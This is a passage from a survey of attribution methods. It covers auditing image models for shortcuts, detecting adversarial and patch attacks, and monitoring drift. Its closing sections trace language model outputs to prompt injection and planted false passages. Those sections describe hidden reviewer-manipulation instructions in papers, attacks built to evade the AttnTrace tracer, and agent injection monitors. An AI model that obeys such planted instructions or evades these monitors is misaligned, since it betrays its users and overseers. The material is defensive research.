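A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can test for it more directly than with a heat map, by adding the suspected signal, such as a tag, to images without it and checking whether the output changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this test to confirm that their planted shortcuts had worked. Adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images into the class associated with it in a model they counted as relying on a shortcut, compared with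 fewer than 10% in a clean model.

Attributions would be most valuable when the developer doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut. The 2022 experiments compare cases with and without such a suspicion, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The planted signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The table gives the SSIM results for plain gradient maps and the hospital tag. The first two columns of results compare the maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, and the last compares the two models' maps with each other.

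| Images | Shortcut model, tag present | Clean model, tag present | Shortcut and clean models compared, no tag present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The first column suggests that a developer who looks for the tag will find it highlighted. But this is weak evidence of a shortcut because, as the second column shows, the clean models' maps resembled the tag-only map nearly as much, and on dog photographs they resembled it more. Some of the clean models' highlighting may be accurate, since a tag can shift a model's score without changing the label. Even so, a developer who took a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would sometimes reject a sound model. Comparing the map with one from a model known to be clean would reduce this risk, as would testing the model directly with and without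 the tag.

The last column represents a developer who does not know about the tag and has only images without it. The paper concludes that the maps would not reveal the fault. The two models' maps did differ, since an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. But the developer normally has only one of the two models, and nothing in that model's maps looks like a tag.

This is harder than the horse audit, where the tag was visible in some of the pictures, because a faithful heat map cannot highlight something that is not in the image. A shortcut learned from the data must appear in the training images, so a developer should audit those as well as a clean test set.

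Some shortcuts are hard to find with attributions. The methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was, so a highlighted background could mean blur, colour or an object. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray, and evidence of the scanner may be spread across the whole image.

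Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than these results suggest. Using pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it for each planted signal. They used heat maps from 70 models of each kind to train a second program to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would be right half the time.

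When the shortcut was a stripe, the program was right 83% of the time. On images without the stripe, its accuracy was 90% for the class associated with the stripe and 69% for other classes. The models' maps therefore differed systematically even on these images, often in ways that people could not see. But the program had learned from 140 models whose status the researchers knew, all with the same stripe, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such collection.

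### What people conclude from the maps

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw dog pictures with the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Attribution method | Median rating, sound model | Median rating, model relying on backgrounds |
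|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants who saw the faulty model reported that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many were unsure what this meant, and some still recommended the model. They were more decisive about a model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but they relied mostly on its visibly wrong predictions. Reviewers would not have that clue when a shortcut produces correct predictions.

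The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. In both groups, the median rating of the shortcut model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Participants rejected the model, with a median rating of 2, only when they had been told about the possible signals and used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

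Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools do not work when practitioners use them. If people use the rating to decide whether to deploy a model, a 3 for the flawed model is a failure. But the SmoothGrad groups gave the sound model a 4, so the maps may have prompted some doubt about the flawed one. That doubt could still be useful if the next step is an experiment instead of a release.

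*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether people with machine learning experience could work out how two models differed. Both models were meant to detect trains and buses, but one was trained on images in which cars, vans and trucks carried the positive label. Participants studied 32 examples and then judged, for 12 new images, which model was more likely to be right. Some saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, and others saw an "oracle" map designed to reveal the answer.

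Participants were right 67.8% of the time without maps, 80.0% with SmoothGrad maps during training only, 48.9% with SmoothGrad maps throughout, and 75.6% with the oracle map throughout. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the drop to 48.9% came close (p = 0.010 against a threshold of 0.0083). The study was small and could have missed a modest benefit.

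The participants' descriptions of the models are more relevant to audits. The fault was that one model responded to cars and other vehicles. Of the participants without maps, 16.7% mentioned it, compared with 12.5% of those with real maps and 41.7% of those with the oracle map. Better maps might help people describe a fault, although more than half missed this one even with a map built to reveal it.

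Maps may also distract people from simpler patterns. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Blurring did not change the model's negative answers. Of the participants without maps, 83.3% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with real maps. Some of the others offered elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour.

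### Do attributions teach developers anything new?

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors ("trojans") in an image classifier. Some responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face that made the classifier label any picture "bullfrog". Others responded to an image style or to an ordinary object such as a fork. The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch and measured how closely each heat map matched the patch's location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without any access to the model.

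The result depends on the measure. When Casper compared maps by their average distance from the correct one, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all but one usually did worse than a blank map. This standard is harsh because a map can clearly highlight the patch and still lose points for faint marks elsewhere. A planted trigger is an unusually strong association, so real faults may be harder to find.

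Casper and colleagues' more basic objection is that a method that explains given inputs can reveal a trigger only if the developer already has an input that contains it, in which case the developer could find the same fault by watching how the model handles that input. They favour synthesising new images that provoke a particular output, but in surveys of 1,000 people, no single method of this kind helped participants pick the right trigger from eight options more than half the time.

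Casper has also argued that attributions have rarely taught anyone something new about a model. He names one exception, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022), which used a classifier that screened story continuations for injuries. Attributions showed people which words, or parts of words, most influenced the classifier, and people used these scores to decide what to change in a text as they searched for similar texts that the classifier would get wrong. This worked, but it took a great deal of human effort and found errors only in texts similar to the starting one.

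The padding shortcut looks like another exception. Nobody had planted it, and researchers found it by clustering heat maps after people had missed it. The horse tags were also new to the people who found them. But Casper is right that such cases are few, and the known ones do not show that attributions work better than looking through the data. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study of image tasks in which showing people heat maps was no more effective than showing them the most similar training images.

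Developers also find shortcuts without attributions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that many of these models could answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, which exposed accidental patterns in the data. Lee and colleagues say people often find such faults by chance or intuition. They argue that interpretability could make the search more systematic, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

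The horse audit met part of that standard because the researchers used the heat map to make a testable prediction, then checked it by removing and adding the tag. An auditor who relies on the heat map alone has only a suspicion, and the results for clean models in the 2022 tests show how easily that suspicion can be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the audit before using it on the real model. The developer trains other models that must rely on known features, then checks whether the chosen attribution method highlights those features. The same test could be used on the people who will read the maps, if they aren't told which features were planted. It should include faint and missing signals as well as watermarks, because a method that finds a bold watermark may still miss a blurred background.

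## Can a program use attributions to select suspicious inputs or detect drift?

An audit before release requires people to look at heat maps, but once a model is in use, a program can score every input's attributions and alert a reviewer only when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers have tried this on individual images that an attacker has altered, and on tables of customer or census records whose make-up changes over time.

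### Spread-out scores in tampered images

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) noticed in *ML-LOO* that such changes alter an image's attributions much more visibly than the image itself. They computed leave-one-out scores for the predicted class by masking one pixel at a time, and found that the scores were more spread out for adversarial images than for natural ones. They suspect that attacks push an image into a region where the model's output is unstable.

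Their program measures the spread of an image's scores with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If a quarter of the scores are below −0.01 and a quarter are above 0.02, the range is 0.03. The program flags the image if the range exceeds a threshold.

This simple version works poorly when the attacker varies how confident the model is in the wrong label. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute leave-one-out scores for neurons in the network's middle layers, which they expect to retain signs of uncertainty even when the final output is confident. A logistic regression combines the spreads for the different neurons into one suspicion score. The researchers trained it on 1,000 tampered images and their originals, then tested it on another 1,000 pairs.

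The table shows results for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the label. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and ResNet and DenseNet are two types of image network. In the last row, the attacker varied the model's confidence in the wrong label.

| Images and network | AUROC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
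|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, varied confidence | 0.840 | 25% | 42% | 59% |

A team that could tolerate false alarms on only 1% of normal images would catch 7% of the attacks, despite the high AUROC of 0.958. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would give a reviewer too many normal images to check. Since most images in ordinary use are untampered, the first column of hit rates is the most relevant to a reviewer.

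Attributions seem to improve detection, though not consistently. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, a detector that used the hidden layers' outputs without attributions had an AUROC of 0.990, almost the same as ML-LOO's, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 55% of attacks, while ML-LOO caught 86%. With the DenseNet, however, another detector without attributions caught 48% and ML-LOO caught 33%. ML-LOO's lead was clearest on attacks with varied confidence, where the three competing detectors had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.65.

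Yang and colleagues also trained the detector on the Carlini-Wagner attack alone and tested it on five others. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 on three of them, 0.88 on the fourth and 0.80 on the fifth, an older attack that changes the whole image in a single step. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 4% of the images tampered with by this older attack. A team can't assume that a detector trained on one kind of tampering will recognise another kind.

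Leave-one-out scores also take a lot of computation, since even a 32 × 32 image needs 1,024 extra runs of the model. The middle-layer scores need no further runs, because the program can read those neurons' outputs during those runs.

### Signatures from the last hidden layer

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, score internal neurons instead of pixels. They compute a SHAP value for each class for every neuron in the last layer before the output. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 such neurons and 10 classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 numbers. A second neural network learns to separate the signatures of normal images from those of tampered ones.

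The researchers give the example of a car picture that an attack had altered so that the model classified it as a cat. The picture still looked like the same car to a person, but its signature combined parts of the typical car pattern and the typical cat pattern. The researchers think this happens because an attack can easily alter fragile features that the model relies on, but not sturdier ones, such as wheels and windows.

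The detector had an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers repeatedly left one type of attack out of training and then tested the detector on that type. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST. This is encouraging, although the detector had still learned from many related attacks. The CIFAR-10 training set alone contained about 10,000 tampered images.

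It is less clear how much the SHAP calculation contributed, because Fidel and colleagues don't report a comparison with a detector trained on the penultimate layer's activations. The raw score for a class is a weighted sum of those activations. If SHAP explains that score and treats the neurons as independent, each SHAP value is the neuron's activation minus its average, multiplied by a fixed weight. The 640 values would then be rescaled copies of 64 activations, and a detector could learn from the activations directly. If SHAP explains the probability instead, the values are not simple copies.

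### Testing the highlighted region

Some attackers use a visible object that works on many images, such as a sticker that makes a classifier report "toaster" wherever someone places it. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, detect such objects by combining a heat map with an experiment:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep the region where the map is above 15% of its maximum.
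2. Make maps for other classes that the model finds in parts of the image. Subtract them from the first map to get narrower regions that leave out ordinary objects.
3. Paste each region onto a set of clean images and count how many now receive the suspicious label.
4. Paste the same shapes filled with random noise and record the model's average confidence. If it stays high, the region did not change the labels merely by covering up what was in the picture.
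5. Flag the input if the two measurements fall outside a boundary fitted to clean images.

This automates the check from the horse audit, in which researchers pasted a source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari. The heat map is used only to locate a candidate region, and the experiment then tests whether it is suspicious. The program can therefore raise a flag even when a faithful map looks ordinary, and a strange map need not cause a false alarm.

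| Attack | Model's task | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square that triggers a planted behaviour | Recognising faces | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Yellow flower on a stop sign, planted through the training data | Reading road signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| "Toaster" patch added to the image file | Recognising objects | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch filmed beside a banana | Recognising objects | 93.7% | 9.8% |

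The hit rates count only attacks that fooled the model. For example, the digital patch fooled it on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet caught 333 of those.

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker road-sign result to that network's coarser heat maps. Its grid was 12 × 12, compared with 16 × 16 for the face network, so the cut-out regions probably included parts of the sign as well as the flower. The method flagged 19 of 145 clean stop signs, a false alarm rate of 13.1%. That rate would be a serious problem for a camera that reads thousands of signs a day, almost none of them tampered with.

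SentiNet needs clean images but no examples of attacks, which is an advantage over the other two detectors. It also gives the reviewer a region to inspect and evidence that the region changes the model's answers on other images. However, it covers only attacks that are confined to a small area and work on many images. It isn't designed to find the faint, image-wide changes that ML-LOO targets.

These results date from 2018 to 2020 and come from small image classifiers. Detection rates generally fall when an attacker designs the input to evade the detector. Fidel and colleagues acknowledge that defences in general have this problem, but leave testing their own detector against such attacks to future work. Chou and colleagues tested such attacks on SentiNet and report that it withstood them, because shrinking a patch's heat map also made the patch less effective. But they also found that an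 attacker who could alter the whole image could produce almost any heat map.

### Detecting drift from attributions

Detecting drift requires a different calculation, because each case may look normal on its own. For example, a bank's loan model might receive applications this year that are individually ordinary but have a different mix of incomes and debts from last year's. The bank cannot check the model's accuracy because it does not yet know the true outcomes, but it can compare this year's inputs, outputs or attributions with last year's.

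Lundberg and colleagues suggested in 2020 that developers monitor SHAP values to find bugs in the systems that feed data to a model. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, turned the idea into a general test:

1. Compute SHAP values for reference cases that resemble the training data but were not used in training.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new cases.
3. Train a second, simple classifier to tell from a case's SHAP values whether it is a reference case or a new one.
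4. Test the classifier on cases it has not seen, and raise an alarm if its AUROC is clearly above 0.5.

Suppose a model computes f = x₁ + x₂, and on the reference data the two features are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean of x₁ then rises by 1 and the mean of x₂ falls by 1, the sum keeps the same mean and spread, so someone who monitored only the outputs would see no change.

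For this model, the SHAP values are φ₁ = x₁ − μ₁ and φ₂ = x₂ − μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the reference means. Both average 0 on the reference data, while on the new data φ₁ averages 1 and φ₂ averages −1. A classifier can combine them as φ₁ − φ₂. The mean of this difference moves from 0 to 2, and its standard deviation is √2 in both groups, which gives d′ = 2/√2 = 1.41 and an AUROC of Φ(1.41/√2) = 0.84. The classifier's weights also show the developer which features moved and in which direction.

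Because of completeness, attributions must change whenever the distribution of outputs changes. They can also change when the outputs do not, so in the example they reveal a change that the outputs miss. But a classifier trained on the inputs x₁ and x₂ would do exactly as well there, with an AUROC of 0.84, because each SHAP value is the feature minus a constant.

Attributions can be more useful than inputs for detecting drift when the model ignores some of the inputs. If a feature the model does not use rises by one standard deviation, a classifier trained on the inputs can reach an AUROC of 0.76 and raise a pointless alarm. The feature's SHAP value is always 0, so the attribution test's AUROC stays at 0.5. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a simulation with 50,000 cases per group.

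This protection is weaker for features that the model uses only slightly. For f = x₁ + 0.01x₂, the SHAP values for x₂ would be a hundred times smaller, but a classifier could multiply them by a hundred and detect the shift just as easily. So although a low AUROC indicates that the attributions look alike, a high one can result from a change that barely affects the output.

### How well the drift test works

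In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) compares the attribution test with simpler monitors. In a simulation, two features became increasingly correlated while each one's distribution stayed the same. In an experiment on US census data, Mougan Navarro trained a model to predict income using only records of white people, then gradually added people from an ethnic group absent from the training data. The model did not receive ethnicity as an input.

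The table shows the correlation between each monitor's signal and the size of the shift. A value of 1 means the signal rose linearly as the shift grew.

| What the monitor compares | Simulation | New group, boosted trees | New group, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Outputs, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
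| Outputs, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The model's uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The attribution test was the most consistent across the three columns, but simpler monitors performed similarly. In the simulation, measuring the distance between output distributions did almost as well. On the census data, comparing inputs one feature at a time did as well or slightly better, with a fraction of the computation.

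The two low scores for inputs in the simulation may partly reflect the methods used to test them. A test that looks at one feature at a time cannot detect a change in how two features move together. Neither can a logistic regression on the raw features, because it only adds them up with weights. If the comparison used that kind of classifier, a more flexible one might have closed much of the gap. The correlations also don't give hit or false alarm rates, so a developer cannot use them to choose a threshold.

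The thesis also trained models on Californian census records from 2014 and applied them to every state's records from 2018. One model predicted whether people aged 18 to 35 still lived at the same address as a year earlier. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for inland states and higher for Puerto Rico, where citizenship was among the features behind the difference. In the main comparison, California's 2018 data was closest to the reference data. These results are plausible and suggest where a developer could investigate, but they do not show that the model was less accurate in Puerto Rico.

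Mougan and colleagues limited their tests to tabular data and left images and text as an open question.

### Drift that matters and drift that does not

Attributions can change without a loss of accuracy, and vice versa. In the earlier example, if the true outcome is still x₁ + x₂ plus noise, the model is exactly as accurate after the shift as before, but the drift test has an AUROC of 0.84 and raises an alarm.

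Now suppose that the inputs stay the same but the outcome becomes x₁ − x₂. Such a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs is called *concept shift*. The model still computes x₁ + x₂, so its predictions are off by 2x₂. Its inputs, outputs and attributions have the same distributions as before, so the drift test has an AUROC of 0.5 and raises no alarm despite the large errors.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy without true outcomes. This limitation applies to every monitor that has only unlabelled data, unless one assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. A pandemic that changes what people buy, one of the paper's examples, would break this assumption.

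Attributions can help once outcomes are available. An earlier workshop paper, *Explanation Shift* (2022), trained one model on outcomes equal to x₁²x₂ plus noise and another on outcomes equal to x₁x₂² plus noise. Its tests found no difference between the two versions in the distributions of inputs, outcomes or predictions, but the SHAP values differed. A bank with recent loan outcomes could train a new model on them and compare its attributions with the old model's to see which relationships had changed. By then the bank could also measure the old model's accuracy directly, so the attributions would be more useful for explaining a fault than for finding it.

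Another part of Mougan Navarro's thesis uses the model's uncertainty as a proxy for lost performance, and feature attributions to explain which features raised that uncertainty. Uncertainty's low scores in the table look less damaging for this purpose, because many shifts do no harm and a monitor of harm should not respond to every shift in proportion to its size. But the proxy can fail, because a model can be confidently wrong after concept shift.

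A drift alarm is therefore best used as a reason to collect true outcomes for a sample of the new cases. The developer can use the classifier to help choose the sample, because it also scores how much each case's attributions differ from those in the reference data. The developer should also include some randomly chosen cases, or the sample will not show how accurate the model is overall.

### Explaining an alarm that something else raised

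Attribution methods are also used in anomaly detection to explain the score that a separate detector, trained to recognise normal data, gives each case. Fidel and colleagues point out that such explanations are especially important because developers usually don't know every type of anomaly in advance.

Integrated gradients can explain a detector's score by using a normal case as the baseline. Suppose a detector scores a card payment at 0.9 and a typical payment at 0.1. The method might attribute 0.6 of the 0.8 difference to the amount, 0.2 to the country and nothing to the time of day. A fraud analyst would then check the amount first.

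*Likelihood compensation* is a related method for models that predict a quantity. If a building used far more electricity than a model predicted, the method looks for a small correction to the model's inputs that would make the observed use likely. A large correction to the outdoor temperature could point an engineer to a faulty thermometer, or to equipment that is behaving as if the day were hotter.

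In both cases the attributions come after the detector has flagged something, so they cannot change its hit rate or false alarm rate. They can only affect how quickly and accurately the reviewer handles the flagged items.

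## Can attributions trace a language model's odd output to the text that caused it?

A classifier gives one label, so an attribution method has one number to explain, the score for that label. A large language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The analyst must therefore choose what to explain: the whole answer, one sentence, a single token, or the model's preference for one token over another.

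The input is also much longer. A model may read tens of thousands of tokens before it responds if it answers questions from a company's files or works as an *agent*, a model that takes actions such as sending emails. Scoring each token separately can take a lot of computation and gives a heat map that few people would have time to read. Many methods therefore treat each sentence or passage as one feature. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) use the term "context traceback" for finding the passages in a model's input that contributed most to its output.

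So far, this kind of tracing has mainly been used in security. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. In *knowledge corruption*, the attacker plants false passages in a collection that the system searches for answers. In both cases, the cause of a bad answer may be a few lines in a very long context.

### Removing passages: ContextCite

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies LIME's procedure to passages:

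1. The model answers a question using the whole context.
2. A program removes a random subset of the passages and computes how probable the same answer is given the rest. It repeats this for many subsets.
3. The program fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from which passages were present, and its coefficients are the attributions.

The fit is sparse, which means that most coefficients come out as exactly zero. In its simplest form, it minimises

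Σₛ (pₛ − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here pₛ is the answer's probability with subset s, zᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if not, and λ sets how strongly the fit penalises large coefficients.

Random subsets help when, for example, two planted passages state the same false answer. Leave-one-out would give both passages a score of zero, as it did for the two redundant problems in the credit example. Some random subsets lack both passages, so the fit can give each passage a positive coefficient.

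The drawback is cost, because the model has to process a long context again for every subset.

### Reading attention weights: AttnTrace

AttnTrace uses attention weights, which a language model computes anyway. They determine how much each earlier token feeds into the model's representation of a later one. Attention did badly in Zhou and colleagues' test with planted words in beer reviews, and Wang and colleagues also find that a plain average of the weights is noisy. They use this procedure instead:

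1. Run a model on the instruction, the context and the finished answer together, and average the attention from the answer's tokens to each context token over all the model's layers.
2. Score each passage by the average of its five highest-scoring tokens. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, which may summarise the sentence before them.
3. Repeat this on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, and average the scores.
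4. Return the five passages with the highest scores.

The subsets address a problem similar to the one in the ContextCite example. The weights in each attention calculation add up to 1, so if m tokens are equally relevant, none can receive more than 1/m. Ten planted passages that all support the same answer therefore lower each other's scores. A smaller subset contains fewer of them, so each one can score higher.

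Wang and colleagues tested the methods on contexts containing malicious text they had planted. For three datasets, they inserted an instruction at five random places in contexts that averaged over 10,000 words, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. For the other three, they planted five false passages per question in a large collection, from which the system retrieved 50 passages. The table shows the average running time and *precision*, the share of the five returned passages that were malicious. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

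| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Each passage alone | ContextCite | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (instructions) | 0.17, 192 s | 0.94, 4 s | 0.72, 411 s | 0.99, 22 s |
| NarrativeQA (instructions) | 0.21, 464 s | 0.95, 5 s | 0.78, 648 s | 0.96, 44 s |
| QMSum (instructions) | 0.19, 182 s | 0.98, 4 s | 0.90, 362 s | 0.99, 19 s |
| NQ (false passages) | 0.24, 33 s | 0.87, 2 s | 0.83, 180 s | 0.96, 9 s |
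| HotpotQA (false passages) | 0.27, 27 s | 0.77, 2 s | 0.74, 170 s | 0.95, 8 s |
| MS-MARCO (false passages) | 0.34, 19 s | 0.74, 2 s | 0.74, 102 s | 0.89, 6 s |

AttnTrace did best throughout, although the ContextCite results come from a paper on a competing method. Leave-one-out failed because each text that caused the odd output had four others that could produce the same output when it was removed. Plain gradients did even worse, with a precision of 0.11 on NQ, about the same as random guessing.

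For hidden instructions, a much simpler method was nearly as good: give the model one passage at a time and measure how probable the answer is. This works for attacks in which each passage is enough by itself, but it can miss passages that work only in combination. When two passages had to work together, AttnTrace still found 98% to 99% of them. Its precision was only about 0.4, because it returned five passages when two were responsible. An investigator who doesn't know how many passages are responsible can expect the list to include some that aren't.

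Deleting the returned passages tests more directly whether they caused the output. When each MuSiQue context contained three copies of an attack instruction, deletion reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%.

AttnTrace needs access to attention weights, which companies do not release for closed models. Wang and colleagues therefore used Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers that other models had written. With GPT-5's answers, deleting the passages it identified reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. This shows that another model can be used to locate the cause, although its attention weights do not show what happened inside GPT-5.

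The researchers also tried to evade the method by optimising a malicious passage to draw little of the model's attention while still causing the wrong answer. AttnTrace ranked the passage first in every successful attack. Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces worked slightly better for the attacker, and AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces.

### A concealed instruction in a scientific paper

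The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, in white or tiny text, to get favourable reviews from language models. Wang and colleagues took one such paper from the internet and asked GPT-4o-mini to review it. The review strongly recommended acceptance.

They then split the paper's 18,350 words into 100-word segments and ran AttnTrace, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the stand-in. The run took 36.2 seconds, and the highest-scoring segment contained the hidden instruction. An editor would need to read only that segment to see that something was wrong.

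This is a single case, and a fairly easy one, because the instruction was explicit and the PDF conversion software had already made the invisible text readable. A program that searched the converted text for commands addressed to a language model would probably have found it too. Every paper has a top-ranked segment, including an honest paper that deserves its good review, so a high score alone is not evidence of manipulation. The editor learns about the manipulation by reading the segment.

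### Explaining ordinary mistakes

Language models also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with their input. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, examined such failures by asking why a model preferred a wrong token to a right one. They explain the difference between the two tokens' *logits*, or raw scores:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

Anything in the input that raises both logits equally has no effect on their difference, Δℓ. AttnLRP, a variant of LRP, divides this difference among the input tokens. Tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the mistake, and those with negative scores pushed it towards the right alternative. AttnLRP doesn't strictly preserve the total, so the scores may not add up to Δℓ.

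Most of the work comes before the attribution. Four other language models each propose the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people check the cases where at least two agree. The researchers then look for a replacement token that would lead back to a correct answer. They also require Δℓ to be above 1, which means the model assigned the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

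| Benchmark | Task | Model that failed | Failures | With a usable pair of tokens | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The method therefore did not apply to most failures. On IFEval and GAIA2, this was usually because no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. Tan and colleagues suggest that this requirement could be relaxed. When they tried other plausible replacements in 12 cases, an average of about 7.5 of the 10 tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same.

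The input heat map alone explained most of the usable failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. It did worse on MATH, where many failures remained unexplained even after the researchers built an attribution graph, a map of how influence passed between the model's layers. In one of these, the model chose the digit 0 over 1 when calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, and a heat map over the question cannot show where a calculation went wrong.

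In a supplementary analysis of IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heat map gave no clue for 23 of 57 usable failures, or 40%. It gave a clue for between 5% and 14% of all the original failures, depending on whether these benchmarks had 57 usable cases or the roughly 145 implied by the percentages in the table.

In the most common type of failure, the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the input. For example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the request did not make the comma less likely in that model, but it clearly did in a larger one. In other failures, especially in coding and agent tasks, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant.

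Tan and colleagues checked the scores on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the mistake. They had to mask 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. This suggests that AttnLRP identifies influential tokens, though the model's new choice did not have to be correct.

Deciding whether a heat map explains a failure is partly a matter of judgment. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the categories, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. They also knew the right answer when they looked at the maps, which makes it easier to see a reason for the mistake.

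Tan and colleagues also compare models of different sizes and versions of one model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, at different stages of training. As the models improved, the scores shifted towards the right tokens, which they take as evidence of genuine improvement. But some of this shift is almost automatic, because Δℓ becomes negative when a model comes to prefer the right token, and scores that roughly divide up Δℓ tend to become negative too. The models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

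### From tracing a cause to raising a flag

Contrastive attribution starts with an answer that someone already knows is wrong. AttnTrace also starts after a tester, a user, a fact-checking system or a separate detector has judged the output malicious. Its precision measures how well it finds the text that caused the output, when such text is present. A method for flagging abnormal behaviour must also avoid flagging normal cases, and checking this requires measuring its false alarm rate on clean inputs.

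Tracing can still help a detector by reducing the amount of text it has to process. Wang and colleagues tested this with DataSentinel, an existing detector of prompt injection that wrongly flagged every clean long context they gave it. When they ran it on only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false alarm rate fell to 6% or less, but it now missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack.

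*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents built on this principle. When an agent is about to act, the monitor uses attention weights to find the three short stretches of text that most influenced the action. A second language model reads those stretches, the user's request, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It then gives a brief reason and a verdict, and quotes the suspected instruction so that a reviewer can check it.

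On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, AgentWatcher reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22% to 1% or less. The agent completed 71% of its normal tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without it. On six collections of long documents, no more than 6% of attacks succeeded. Each check took 8.2 seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

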